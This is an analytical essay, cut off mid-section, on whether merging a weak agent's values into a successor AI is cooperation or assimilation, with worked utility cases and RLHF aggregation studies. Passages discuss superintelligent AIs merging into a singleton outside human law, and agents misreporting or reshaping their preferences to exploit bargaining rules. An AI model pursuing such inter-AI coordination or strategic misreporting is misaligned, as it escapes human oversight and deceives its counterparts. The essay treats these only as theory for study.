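# Absorbing a Weaker Party's Values: Cooperation or Assimilation?

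## What is a merger of values, and what can a weak party keep in it?

In a merger of values, two agents with different goals hand control to a single successor that pursues a combination of those goals. Writers on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) proposed it as a way for powerful AI systems to settle a conflict without fighting. The mathematics behind it is older and comes from welfare economics, which studies how to combine the good of many people into one measure, and from bargaining theory, which studies how parties divide the gains from an agreement. In most versions of the proposal, the successor gives more weight to the stronger party's goals.

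When the parties are very unequal, it is hard to tell whether a merger is cooperation or assimilation. Suppose the successor weights one side's goals at 99% and the other's at 1%. The weaker side has signed an agreement, and its goals appear in the successor's design. But it no longer controls anything, and a 1% weight might not lead the successor to do anything on its behalf.

"Absorption" is a neutral word for incorporating a weak party's values into such a successor. "Cooperation" means an arrangement that each party has reason to accept by its own values and in which each remains a party. "Assimilation" means absorption after which the weak party's values no longer affect what happens, or no one remains who can speak or decide for it. Both definitions are provisional. Taken strictly, the second counts any merger that dissolves the weak party as assimilation, even if its goals fare well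 afterwards, and that may be wrong.

### Utility functions, weights and disagreement points

Decision theorists describe an agent's goals with a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. The agent tries to maximise the expected value of this number, which is its average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For example, an agent that scores one point per paperclip is indifferent between five paperclips for certain and a coin toss for ten. The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. As Greaves explains in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, if *u* describes an agent's preferences, then so does *au* + *b*, for any positive number *a* and any number *b*.

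The successor needs one objective. The usual candidate is a merged utility function, which for two parties S and W looks like this:

U = w_S · u_S + w_W · u_W

Each *w* is a weight, the number that multiplies a party's utility function in the merged one. The unit of each utility function is arbitrary, so a promise of "1% weight" means nothing until the parties agree on a scale. For example, if both parties score one point for each unit of a resource that goes to their purposes, and the weights are 0.99 for S and 0.01 for W, then a unit spent on W's purposes adds 0.01 to U. Multiplying W's function by 99 leaves W's preferences unchanged, but with the same weight of 0.01, a unit spent on W's purposes now adds 0.99 to U, as much as a unit spent on S's.

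A party's share is what it actually receives, in resources or in satisfaction of its goals. Its share can differ greatly from its weight, because an agent that maximises a weighted sum need not give each party a share proportional to its weight.

Economists judge agreements first by Pareto optimality. An outcome is Pareto optimal when no available alternative would make one party better off without making another worse off. This is a weak requirement. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) studied two players who build a machine to act for both of them. He points out that a machine that serves player 1 and ignores player 2 is Pareto optimal, though one would hardly expect two nations to agree on such a machine.

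They would not agree because player 2 can refuse. The disagreement point is what each party gets if they reach no agreement. For what one party gets at that point, Critch uses the negotiators' term BATNA ("best alternative to negotiated agreement"), and *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (2025), a paper on automated bargaining, uses "reservation value". A party has no reason to accept less than it would get without an agreement. The weak party in a merger is the one that could secure less without an agreement than the strong party could.

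### From corporate mergers to merged minds

Wei Dai's *trade or merge?* (2008), a short message to a mailing list on machine superintelligence, begins with two ordinary corporations that want to cooperate. If they trade, they bear the costs of bargaining, enforcing contracts, and missing deals because each knows things the other does not. Merging removes some of these costs but raises agency costs, the losses a firm suffers when the people who run it pursue their own interests instead of the owners'.

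Dai, a computer engineer, thought that AIs could escape the agency costs. Two AIs would create a third AI to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions, then transfer all their information and physical assets to it. They would have to check only once, during construction, that the new AI would pursue the agreed objective. Dai thought this would be much easier than verifying what code an existing AI is running.

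Dai suggested that any society of AIs might merge voluntarily into a singleton, a single agent that acts for all of them. Minds that cannot fuse but can rewrite themselves could reach the same result if each adopted the common utility function and someone, perhaps a trusted third party, could verify and enforce the change. He called this "voluntary borgification", after the Borg of *Star Trek*, a collective that absorbs other species by force. He thought the process might stop when two such collectives remained, since no third party would be left to oversee the last merger. He did not discuss what happens to a member that brings very little to the merger.

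Dai's later post *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* argues that AIs able to merge their utility functions would have no reason to use law among themselves. Dai was replying to the economist Robin Hanson, who had hoped that very capable robots would keep the peace among themselves by law, and that humans, with few skills left to offer, could live comfortably under the same law. If Dai is right, a weak party that stays outside the merger cannot count on being protected by laws that the strong need for themselves, so staying outside is a worse option than Hanson supposed.

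The proposal is better known as the values handshake, which the blogger Scott Alexander described in *The Hour I First Believed* (2018). He published the essay on 1 April as a deliberately extravagant speculation about God, so it is best to treat it as a thought experiment. In it, an AI built by humans wants to turn the universe into paperclips, and an AI from the Andromeda Galaxy wants thumbtacks. If they fight, each risks annihilation and diverts resources to weapons. The winner may be too damaged to resist a third power, and the loser may do something desperate, such as destroying the universe. If both can predict who would win, they also have little reason to fight. So they merge. If the paperclip AI would have a 60% chance of winning, both rewrite themselves as an agreed successor that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix.

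Alexander compares this with a treaty that gives each AI half the universe, and he prefers the merger for two reasons. Some resources may suit paperclips and others thumbtacks, and a single owner can put each to its best use without negotiating. A merged AI also deals with outsiders as one agent. Both advantages depend on the two AIs becoming one, so a party that insisted on its own territory or veto would probably lose some of both.

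He also considers the weaker members of a larger pact. The pact could give their values less weight. But the members might reason that any of them could have been the weak one, and so agree to give the weak more weight than their strength warrants, as a kind of insurance. The 60–40 story doesn't support this generosity, which depends on agents honouring a bargain they would have struck before they knew how strong they were. A strong party that already knows its strength may see no reason to honour it.

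### Harsanyi's theorem

Why add the utilities at all, when one could multiply them, or look after the worse-off party first? The standard justification goes back to the economist John Harsanyi and his paper *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). In the form that Greaves gives it, his aggregation theorem concerns a fixed, finite population and a set of lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes. Each individual has a ranking of the lotteries, from better to worse for that individual, and there is one overall ranking as well. The theorem assumes three things:

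1. The overall ranking obeys the axioms of expected utility theory, the consistency rules that allow a utility function to represent a ranking.
2. Each individual's ranking obeys them too.
3. If lottery A is at least as good as lottery B for every individual, then A is at least as good overall. If A is also strictly better for someone, then A is strictly better overall.

Given these conditions, one can choose a utility function for each individual such that the overall ranking follows the expected value of their sum. If someone has already fixed the individual scales, the same result takes the form of a weighted sum, with a positive weight for everybody:

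U = w_1 · u_1 + w_2 · u_2 + … + w_n · u_n

Harsanyi's conditions guarantee little to a weak party. The third condition keeps its weight above zero, but that weight could be one in a billion. The conditions do not determine how large the weights are or connect them with anyone's power. Harsanyi also designed his sum to rank situations by how good they are for a group of individuals who remain separate, whereas those who propose mergers use it to combine the parties themselves.

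The theorem evaluates every lottery with one set of probabilities, and Critch recovers Harsanyi's formula only for players who share the same beliefs. He proves that when beliefs differ, a Pareto optimal machine must judge each player's prospects by that player's own beliefs, and must shift its priorities over time towards the player whose beliefs better predict what the machine observes. A weak party's weight would therefore grow or shrink after signing, depending on how well it forecasts. Dai's first recipe averaged the parties' beliefs along with their utilities. Within two months, in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008), he gave an example of two AIs with different beliefs that would both refuse such a merger.

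### Strong and Weak

Two agents, Strong and Weak, contest 100 units of a resource. Each values only the units that go to its own purposes, at one point per unit. If they go to war, Strong has a 99% chance of winning, the fighting destroys 10 units, and the winner takes the other 90. Strong therefore expects 0.99 × 90 = 89.1 units, and Weak expects 0.01 × 90 = 0.9. These two expected values are their disagreement point. Weak's 0.9 is the average of a 99% chance of getting nothing and a 1% chance of getting 90 units.

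An agreement saves the 10 units. Strong gains from any deal that leaves it more than 89.1 units, and Weak from any deal that leaves it more than 0.9, so Weak's share could be anywhere between 0.9 and 10.9. Suppose they copy Alexander's rule and the successor actually divides the resource in proportion to their chances of victory. Strong's purposes then get 99 units and Weak's get 1. Both do better than they would expect from war, but Strong gets 9.9 of the 10 units saved and Weak gets 0.1.

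Instead of merging, Strong could try conquest. The winner would then use the surviving 90 units as it likes, giving the loser's utility function no weight.

They could also divide the territory. Strong would take 99 units and Weak would take 1, and each would run its own part. One ending of the forecasting scenario AI 2027 contains such a deal. China's AI is less capable and has less computing power than its American rival, and the United States gives it some resources in deep space in return for its cooperation. The Chinese AI keeps its own goals in that territory.

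Trade presupposes a division like this. If Weak's unit contained something that Strong needed, they could exchange it for something else, and each would keep the rest of what it had. They would have to bargain over and enforce each exchange.

In a merger, all 100 units go to the successor, and Weak owns none of them. The successor may spend one unit on Weak's purposes, but only for as long as the merged utility function favours doing so. Weak's share can therefore be one unit in both a division and a merger, but Weak owns that unit only in a division.

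### Four things a weak party might keep

Weak might care about that difference because it wants to keep an effect on outcomes, its standing as an agent, the option to leave, or terms it truly consented to. These categories are meant to organize the discussion here, and neither Dai nor Alexander draws them.

To tell whether Weak's values still affect outcomes, we can compare the world that the merged successor brings about with the world that a successor devoted to Strong alone would have brought about. If the two are the same, Weak's values have no effect, whatever their weight in the agreement.

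Weak keeps its standing as an agent if someone remains who holds Weak's values and can speak or decide based on them. This includes voice, the ability to object to an arrangement and seek new terms from inside it. In Dai's main proposal, the two original AIs hand everything over, and he does not say what happens to them next. In his variant for minds that rewrite themselves, both keep running, but the one that used to be Weak now weights Strong's goals ninety-nine times as heavily as its old ones. It is hard to see how it could still represent Weak in a dispute.

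Exit is the ability to leave an arrangement and take back one's resources and independence. If the parties divide territory, Weak can leave any later deal and still have its unit. After a full merger, Weak has given up its assets and may no longer exist as a separate party that could leave.

Consent concerns how the arrangement began. Weak has a reason to accept one certain unit when the alternative is a 99% chance of nothing. It is harder to say whether agreeing in that position is real consent, particularly as the odds of victory that make refusal so risky also set the weights. Consent also does not always accompany voice or exit. Weak might freely choose a merger that leaves it with neither, because it cares only about its goals and expects them to do better that way. An occupied country may keep a parliament and some influence over policy without ever having agreed to the occupation.

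## Does a small weight give the weak party a small share, or nothing?

Suppose that Strong and Weak merge, and their successor gives Strong's utility function a weight of 0.99 and Weak's a weight of 0.01. The successor has 100 units of the resource to spend. These weights can give Weak nothing, a hundredth of a unit, one unit (the share proportional to its weight) or nine units, depending on how each party's utility rises as it gets more.

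### Four worked cases

Let x be the number of units the successor spends on Weak's purposes. It spends the other 100 − x on Strong's purposes, and it chooses x to maximize the merged utility function.

Start with the earlier assumption that each party scores one point for every unit, however many it already has. Such an agent is indifferent between 50 units for certain and a coin toss for 100 or nothing. Economists call its utility linear, because a graph of it is a straight line. The merged utility function is then:

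U = 0.99 · (100 − x) + 0.01 · x = 99 − 0.98x

Every unit that goes to Weak lowers U by 0.98, so the successor sets x to 0 and Weak gets nothing. This is a corner solution, meaning the best choice lies at one end of the range.

A larger weight might still leave Weak with nothing. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, U = 60 − 0.2x, which still falls as x rises, so Strong still gets all 100 units. One of Alexander's two AIs maximizes paperclips and the other maximizes thumbtacks, so their utilities are linear. If the same resources suit both products equally well, a successor that maximizes a weighted sum, with 60% on paperclips and 40% on thumbtacks, would make only paperclips, not the 60–40 mix in his story.

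The successor would not choose by lottery either. If it gave everything to the paperclip side with a probability of 60%, and everything to the thumbtack side otherwise, the expected value of U would be 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40 = 52, whereas making only paperclips gives 60. A 60–40 division maximises U only if the two weights are equal, and then every division gives U = 50, so the successor has no reason to choose that one. The AIs could still get their mix by writing the division into the successor's goal, but that goal would no longer be a weighted sum of their two utility functions.

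Now suppose that each party's utility is the natural logarithm of the units it gets. Going from 1 unit to 10 then adds as much utility as going from 10 to 100, so this agent is indifferent between 10 units for certain and a coin toss between 1 and 100. The merged utility function is:

U = 0.99 · ln(100 − x) + 0.01 · ln(x)

U is highest where a sliver of resource would add the same amount to either term. Since ln(x) rises at a rate of 1/x, that happens when:

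0.99 / (100 − x) = 0.01 / x

Multiplying out gives 0.99x = 1 − 0.01x, so x = 1. Weak's share equals its weight. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the same steps give 60 and 40 units, so Alexander's rule does hold for agents of this kind.

This holds because ln(x) falls without limit as x approaches zero, which makes the first small amount Weak receives enormously valuable. If each party's utility is ln(1 + x) instead, the curve has nearly the same shape but a finite value at zero. The condition becomes 0.99 / (101 − x) = 0.01 / (1 + x), and Weak gets only 0.02 units. The pure logarithm also fits badly with a war that leaves the loser with nothing. An agent with that utility function would regard any chance of ending up with nothing as infinitely bad, so even Strong, with its 1% chance of defeat, would never fight.

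Square-root utility lies between the linear and the logarithmic case. This agent is indifferent between 25 units for certain and a coin toss for 100 or nothing. The square root of x rises at a rate of 1/(2√x), so U is highest when:

0.99 / √(100 − x) = 0.01 / √x

So √x is 1/99 of √(100 − x), and x is 1/9,801 of what Strong gets. Weak receives about 0.01 units, a hundredth of what it got in the logarithmic case. In effect, the successor divides the resource in proportion to the squares of the weights, so weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would give a division of about 69 to 31.

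These three cases belong to one family. Suppose that the value of an extra unit to a party falls in proportion to 1/x^c, where x is what that party already has and c measures how quickly it loses interest in more. Then:

x / (100 − x) = (0.01 / 0.99)^(1/c)

Utility is logarithmic at c = 1 and a square root at c = ½. As c shrinks towards zero, the utilities become linear and Weak's share vanishes. At c = 2, Weak gets about 9.1 units, nine times its weight, and as c grows further the division approaches 50–50. So when both parties care mainly about avoiding poverty, even a very small weight gives Weak a substantial share.

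In the fourth case, Weak has a goal that it can complete with s units. Its utility rises linearly from 0 to 1 as it receives those units, then stays at 1. Strong's utility rises linearly from 0 to 1 over all 100 units. Moving one unit from Strong to Weak lowers Strong's utility by 1/100, which lowers the merged function by 0.99/100 = 0.0099. It also raises Weak's utility by 1/s, which raises the merged function by 0.01/s. The successor therefore serves Weak if 0.01/s is greater than 0.0099, which means s is less than about 1.01.

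So at these weights, Weak gets everything it wants if it wants exactly one unit, but nothing if it wants 1.02 units. The successor won't give it even part of the 1.02 units, because each unit given to Weak would add only 0.0098 to the merged function while still subtracting 0.0099.

### Goals that cost the strong party little

In all four cases, the successor spends something on Weak only when Weak's gain, times 0.01, exceeds Strong's loss, times 0.99. Weak's gain must be more than 99 times Strong's loss. This test is hard to pass when both parties want the same units for similar reasons, but easy when Strong loses little or nothing.

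Suppose Strong can use only 90 of the 100 units. Weak then gets the other 10 under any positive weight, as long as it has a use for them. That is ten times what it would get if the units were divided in proportion to the weights.

Different resources may also suit different purposes, which was one of Alexander's reasons for preferring a merger to a treaty. Suppose Strong wants paperclips, Weak wants thumbtacks, and each scores one point per item. A lump of metal could become one paperclip or 200 thumbtacks. With weights of 0.99 for Strong and 0.01 for Weak, the paperclip adds 0.99 to the merged function and the thumbtacks add 2, so the successor makes thumbtacks. If the lump yielded only 50 thumbtacks, they would add 0.5 and the successor would make the paperclip. A linear Weak can therefore get more than nothing if some resources suit it much better than they suit Strong.

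Some of Weak's goals might require no resources. For example, Weak may want Strong's factories to stay out of one valley, when another valley would suit Strong just as well. The successor then builds in the other valley, however small Weak's weight is. Harsanyi's third condition guarantees this, because it requires an outcome to rank higher whenever it is better for one party and no worse for the other.

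How much Weak gains in this way depends on how much Strong leaves unused. An AI that can turn any kind of matter into paperclips has a use for all of it, including the matter in Weak's valley. Weak does even worse if the two parties' goals are directly opposed, because every gain for Weak is a loss for Strong. Some values may also not fit a scheme of shares.

### The scaling problem

Because the unit of a utility function is arbitrary, a 1% weight has no definite meaning until the parties fix a scale. In the linear case, the scale determines which party gets everything. Multiplying Weak's utility function by 98 still leaves Weak with nothing, while multiplying it by 100 gives Weak all 100 units.

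The fourth case used a common convention that sets each party's worst outcome at 0 and its best at 1. Weak's success depended on this convention. If both parties had instead scored one point per unit, Weak would have got nothing even when it wanted only one unit.

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked on a project to find a single way to settle negotiations or merge competing moral theories. In *Gains from trade* (2013), he reports that the convention of scaling each party's utility from 0 to 1 had the most good properties of any they found, but calls it "a very silly one". His example pairs the New Republic of *Star Wars*, which commands the resources of a galaxy, with a slug that may own one leaf. If both utilities run from 0 to 1 and count equally, a sizeable part of the galaxy's production goes to the slug, and the Republic would refuse such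 a deal.

Armstrong proposed a scale that takes account of power. It sets each party's utility to 0 at the disagreement point, which he calls the default point, and to 1 at what that party would get if it also controlled all of the other party's decisions. Both parties then act to maximise the sum of their rescaled utilities. He called this the Mutual Worth Bargaining Solution, since each party's scale depends on what control of the other would be worth to it.

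Control of the slug is worth one extra leaf to the Republic, while control of the Republic is worth a galaxy to the slug. The rule rescales both gains to one point, which multiplies the Republic's utility function by a huge number and divides the slug's by a huge number. The Republic's preferences therefore dominate the sum, although nobody chose the weights directly.

In the comments, Wei Dai gave two cases in which the rule gives odd results. In one, Alice and Bob each own one unit of a resource. Alice's utility is linear, at one point per unit. Bob gets one point from his first unit and 0.1 points from the next 0.9 units, and anything beyond that adds nothing. Control of Alice would bring Bob only 0.1 points, so the rule multiplies his utility function by ten. Between 1 and 1.9 units, his utility now rises by 10/9 of a point per unit, compared with one point for Alice. Bob therefore ends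 up with 1.9 units and Alice with 0.1, because he had little to gain from having more than one unit.

Dai's other case has two linear agents, Alice and Carol. Because Alice owns slightly more, controlling Carol is worth slightly less to Alice than controlling Alice is to Carol. The rule therefore gives Alice's utility a slightly larger multiplier, and all the resources go to Alice. If Carol had owned slightly more than Alice, Carol would have received everything. Another commenter pointed out that Alice would have reason to refuse a gift that made both of them richer if it put Carol ahead.

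Armstrong agreed that Dai had read the rule correctly, but replied that the problem was not unique to it. When both utilities are linear in the resource, the possible outcomes form a straight line on a graph of one party's utility against the other's. Any rule that maximises a sum will almost always pick one end of that line, whatever scales it uses. Armstrong called this the fundamental theorem of linear programming. He expected it to matter less in practice, because most real agents value each extra unit less than the last, which bends the line into a curve.

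The more powerful party does not always win under his rule. Armstrong gave an example in which Alice has $1,000 and Bob has $1,100. Alice values having all $2,100 at 1, keeping her $1,000 at 0, and having nothing at −1. Bob also values having it all at 1 and keeping his $1,100 at 0, but he values having nothing at −0.5. Giving all the money to Alice scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, while giving it all to Bob scores 1 − 1 = 0. Alice therefore gets everything, because Bob loses less utility than she would from having nothing. If both utilities were linear, all the money would go to Bob.

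The rule doesn't help Weak in the running example. Strong expects 89.1 units from war, and control of Weak would raise that to 100, a gain of 10.9. Weak expects 0.9 units, and control of Strong would gain it 99.1. Dividing each utility function by that party's gain makes a unit for Strong count about nine times as much as a unit for Weak. This gives Weak a weight of about 10%, ten times what it had before. But both utilities are linear, so Weak still gets nothing, which is less than it would expect from war. Armstrong accepted that his rule can leave one side worse off. He argued that a party that doesn't know whom it will meet gains more from such deals than it loses.

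Dai instead suggested rules that do not maximise a sum directly, such as the Nash product. He noted that guaranteeing a gain to both parties generally means choosing the outcome first and working backwards to the weights. Usually, the parties first agree on weights because they seem fair or reflect strength, and then accept the outcome that follows.

*SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) presents a method for training machines on two goals that follows the same reversed order. As a designer gradually raises the weight on one goal from 0 to 1, the best outcome moves along the Pareto front, the set of all Pareto optimal outcomes. It moves unevenly, so a tiny change of weight shifts it a long way in some places and a large change barely shifts it in others. The method measures the distance covered at each weight, so that a designer can pick a position on the front and look up the weight that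 leads there.

Jiang and colleagues prove that every Pareto optimal outcome corresponds to some weight, but only for problems that are suitably curved when described in the right terms. Two linear parties competing for one resource do not meet that condition. Raising Weak's weight from 0.01 to 0.49 leaves its share at zero, and raising it past 0.5 gives Weak everything, so no weight singles out a division in between.

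A party may also lie about its utilities. Armstrong's follow-up, *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable* (2013), shows how a party that knows everyone's preferences can report low utility for every acceptable outcome except its favourite, which forces the rule to choose that one. This works against Armstrong's own rule and two older ones, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions. If both sides do it, they usually end up with no deal. Dai's merging AIs might be able to inspect each other and catch a false report, but a commenter on the first post pointed out that an agent could change its real preferences instead, so that it cared very little about things it did not expect to control. Under Armstrong's rule, that would raise its multiplier without any lie.

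### Evidence from training on weighted sums

Armstrong later considered how to combine the preferences of all humans into one function. In *Combining individual preference utility functions*, he notes that simply summing them might give a majority too much strength. Engineers already face a version of this problem when they train one language model on the judgements of many people, or on several goals at once. The same mathematics applies, although the weights here usually reflect how many people hold a view, or what the designer chose, rather than who would win a war.

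In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. The language model then learns to produce answers with high predicted scores. When people disagree, a single reward model averages their preferences. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) illustrates this with Alexander's numbers. If 60% of people prefer direct answers and 40% prefer answers with careful caveats, a model trained on the average will learn to give direct answers.

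Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, derived how strong this effect is in theory. Suppose that a fraction p of people prefer answer A to answer B, and that the model found both equally likely before this training. The best possible model under the standard training objective then gives the two answers in the ratio:

A / B = (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

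Here β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model, and developers typically set it between 0.01 and 0.1. If 80% of people are on one side and β is 0.1, the 4-to-1 ratio is raised to the tenth power, and the model gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time. A 60–40 split becomes about 98–2.

This is the formula from the worked cases, with β in place of c. The predicted score is linear in how often the model gives each answer, which pushes the model towards always giving the same answer. Only the penalty adds curvature, which favours a mix of answers, and at the usual settings it adds little. Slocum and colleagues split the penalty into two parts so that a developer can reward variety separately, and prove that at one setting the model gives each answer in proportion to its supporters. In practice, their method worked best between that setting and the standard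 one. They suspect this is because some disagreement in the data is random error, which a bias towards the majority helps remove.

Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, used the language model GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users with different preferences. They trained a single reward model on both groups, varied the ratio between them, and measured how often the reward model predicted each group's choices correctly. Random guessing would score 50%.

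| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

A minority that makes up a third of the users already gets predictions no better than chance, and shrinking it to a tenth or less makes fairly little further difference. This looks more like a corner solution, where the minority gets no influence, than like influence in proportion to numbers.

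The smaller experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues is more worrying for a weak party, because the majority's and minority's goals were compatible. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, to write film reviews, using data in which 80% of the preferences favoured positive reviews and 20% favoured short ones. With one reward model, the reviews came out very positive but longer than the minority wanted. When they instead trained the model to maximise the satisfaction of whichever group was worse off, its reviews were both positive and short. An ideal maximiser of a weighted sum should serve a minority's goal when the majority loses little by it, but a system that learns its objective from mixed data may fail to do so.

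Protecting the worse-off group is not always enough either. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated the film-review experiment with minorities of different sizes. The minority had to supply about 20% of the data before the worst-off rule brought it near parity with the majority. The rule estimates each group's preferences from that group's data alone, so it may protect preferences that a small group doesn't actually hold. Learning what the groups have in common from everyone's data improved results by up to 20% in head-to-head comparisons. The same problem might affect a weak party whose values the successor has to infer from behaviour, as it would with humans, but not an AI that could hand over an exact copy of its utility function.

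The scaling problem also occurs in training. A popular method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model write several answers to the same prompt and rewards those that score above the group's average. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that when designers add several scores together, the one that varies most between answers dominates the training signal. If two unrelated scores have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with that signal are about 0.2 and 0.98, even with equal weights.

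Ichihara and colleagues tested this on English-to-Japanese translation, scoring each result for accuracy and for how easily a Japanese reader could read it. The readability score varied more. With Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, GRPO raised readability from 0.67 to 0.90 while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model wrote simple English instead of Japanese and scored 0.99 for readability. They then divided each score by its own standard deviation before adding the two. An AI judge preferred the resulting translations to the untrained model's 68.8% of the time, compared with 35.6% for ordinary GRPO.

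A related fix for groups of people produced a smaller gain. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, scored each answer against the past scores of the group it was meant for, so that answers for hard-to-please groups would not look like failures. When a model had to pick a user's next film from four candidates, accuracy rose from 63.79% to 65.77%. The fix probably mattered less here because the model had each user's profile and history. It could therefore serve users differently, which is closer to dividing a territory than to forcing everyone's preferences into one answer.

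Even with sensible scales, training can improve some goals at the expense of others. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, trained models to answer mathematics questions correctly, briefly and clearly, using nine established ways of combining the three goals. On one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, eight of the nine improved brevity and clarity at the expense of accuracy, and the ninth failed to learn. On the newer Qwen3-1.7B, only the plain weighted sum had this problem, and seven other methods improved all three goals. Accuracy was the hardest goal to learn, so a small weight is not the only thing that can put a goal at risk.

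Lu and Jiang also derived a law that predicts the effect of a small training step. A goal improves if, among the answers the model currently gives, those that score well on that goal also tend to score well on the weighted total. For Strong and Weak, the relevant quantity is:

0.01 · Var(W) + 0.99 · Cov(W, S)

Var(W) measures how much Weak's score varies between answers, and Cov(W, S) measures how far the two parties' scores rise and fall together. At a 1% weight, if both scores vary equally, a correlation below about −0.01 makes the total negative, and the next training step lowers Weak's score. Whether training helps Weak at this weight therefore depends almost entirely on whether its goals happen to align with Strong's. Lu and Jiang built a controller that raises a goal's weight when this total falls too low. On the mathematics questions, it raised final accuracy from 0.358 under the plain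 weighted sum to 0.435, though accuracy still fell from its peak.

Designers can also set the weights with a minimum for each group in mind. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, studied how to spend a limited budget of human feedback when AI guesses must fill in for everyone else. They measure how accurately the training data represents each person's preferences, and prove that maximising the average can leave one group's accuracy arbitrarily close to zero even when the budget could have met every group's needs. With suitable weights, at least one of the best allocations meets everyone's needs, but allocations that don't may tie with it, as in the linear case with equal weights. Adding curvature to the objective, so that it favours the worst-off, is more reliable. They prove that if it favours the worst-off strongly enough, and a single allocation does best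 by the worst-off person, the objective selects that allocation whatever positive weights the designer chose.

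## Which ways of combining values would a weak party have reason to accept?

A weak party has no reason to sign a merger that leaves it worse off, by its own values, than refusing would. In the running example, war gives Strong an expected 89.1 units and Weak an expected 0.9. If both have linear utilities, a successor that gives Strong's utility a weight of 0.99 and Weak's a weight of 0.01 leaves Weak with nothing. So Weak should refuse the merger and accept war instead.

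*Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization* (Zhao, Xu and Luo, 2026) gives the standard formal version of this test. A bargaining problem consists of a disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they fail to agree, and the set of all combinations of utility the parties could reach together. Bargaining makes sense only if at least one of those combinations gives every party at least as much as the disagreement point. For Strong and Weak, any division that gives Weak between 0.9 and 10.9 units passes.

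Changing the weights doesn't help. With linear utilities, the successor gives everything to whichever party has the larger weight, so the other party refuses. At equal weights, the successor is indifferent among all divisions, including those that either party would have gone to war to avoid.

The test is easier to pass when Weak dreads losing everything. With square-root utilities, a 1% chance of winning 90 units in a war is worth only 0.009 certain units to Weak. Merging with the same weights gives it about 0.0102 units, so it accepts. If utility is ln(1 + x) instead, war is worth about 0.046 certain units and the merger offers 0.02, so Weak refuses. Passing the test is therefore little evidence that Weak does well, since a party that fears total loss will accept a very small share.

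### Two goals that cannot share a universe

Dai noticed in September 2008 that his own proposal could fail this test. In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, one AI wants paperclips and another wants staples. Each scores 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes its favourite item, and 0 otherwise. They cannot both score 1, and both score 0 if they fight a war that ruins everything or split the universe evenly.

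A merged AI that adds the two utility functions scores 1 for reaching either goal, so it pursues whichever goal is more likely to succeed, even if the difference is tiny. If the AIs can work out in advance which goal that is, the AI with the other goal refuses to merge. Dai thought that AI should agree only if the merger gives it a chance of success close to 50%.

The 50% figure makes sense only if the two AIs are about equally strong. Suppose instead that a war between Strong and Weak has a 10% chance of ruining the universe for both, and that Strong wins 99% of the wars that don't. War then gives Strong an 89.1% chance (0.9 × 0.99) of reaching its goal, and Weak a 0.9% chance. These are the same numbers as in the running example, but as chances instead of units. Compared with war, both parties gain from any lottery that gives Weak a chance between 0.9% and 10.9% and Strong the rest.

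But an agent that maximises expected utility never strictly prefers such a lottery to both of its outcomes, because the lottery's expected utility is an average of their utilities and cannot exceed the higher one. A merged AI that rates paperclips even slightly above staples would make paperclips without holding the lottery. Dai concluded that two rational AIs might agree to merge only into an AI that standard decision theory counts as irrational. He suspected that the theory fits individuals and needs extending for agents that represent groups.

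His other example, about differing beliefs, shows that even equally strong parties can have reason to reject a merger. Two AIs find a safe with a combination lock, and each attempt to open it costs $1. Each AI values the contents at 3 points and the best other use of the dollar at 2. Each is 90% sure that it knows the combination, but they have different combinations in mind. Alone, each would expect 2.7 points from trying. A merged AI that averages their beliefs would give each guess a 45% chance and expect only 1.35 points from an attempt, so it would leave the safe shut. Both AIs can foresee this, so neither will merge.

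The paperclip and staple AIs could still hand their assets to a process they both trust, which would draw a winner and build an AI that maximises only the winner's utility function. That AI would be an ordinary maximiser, because the draw took place before it existed. However, it would give no weight to the loser's goal.

### What a 1% lottery is worth

In the running example, a lottery could give Weak a 1% chance of getting all 100 units. Weak would expect 1 unit and Strong 99, which is more than either would expect from war. If Weak values units linearly, it is indifferent between this lottery and one certain unit. But it has a 99% chance of getting nothing, in which case its values have no further effect on the world and it has been assimilated by the provisional definition. War carries the same 99% risk, and Weak would get slightly fewer units if it won.

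Whether Weak should prefer a lottery or a division depends on its utility function. With square-root utility, war is worth 0.095 to Weak, the lottery is worth 0.1, and one certain unit is worth 1, so Weak would accept the lottery over war but would much rather have the unit. In Dai's 60% case, Weak would prefer a 1% chance of the whole, because a 1% share would be useless to it.

A lottery is also hard to enforce between unequal parties. If Weak wins the draw, Strong has to give up everything to an opponent it would almost certainly have beaten. Unless Strong gave up control of its assets before the draw, it can refuse, and Weak's 1% chance would have been worthless from the start.

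### Dividing the gains from peace

Bargaining theorists usually start from the gains that an agreement makes possible. John Nash proposed in 1950 that the parties should choose the outcome that maximises the product of their gains over the disagreement point. If both parties are linear and x is the number of units that go to Weak, that product is:

(100 − x − 89.1) · (x − 0.9) = (10.9 − x) · (x − 0.9)

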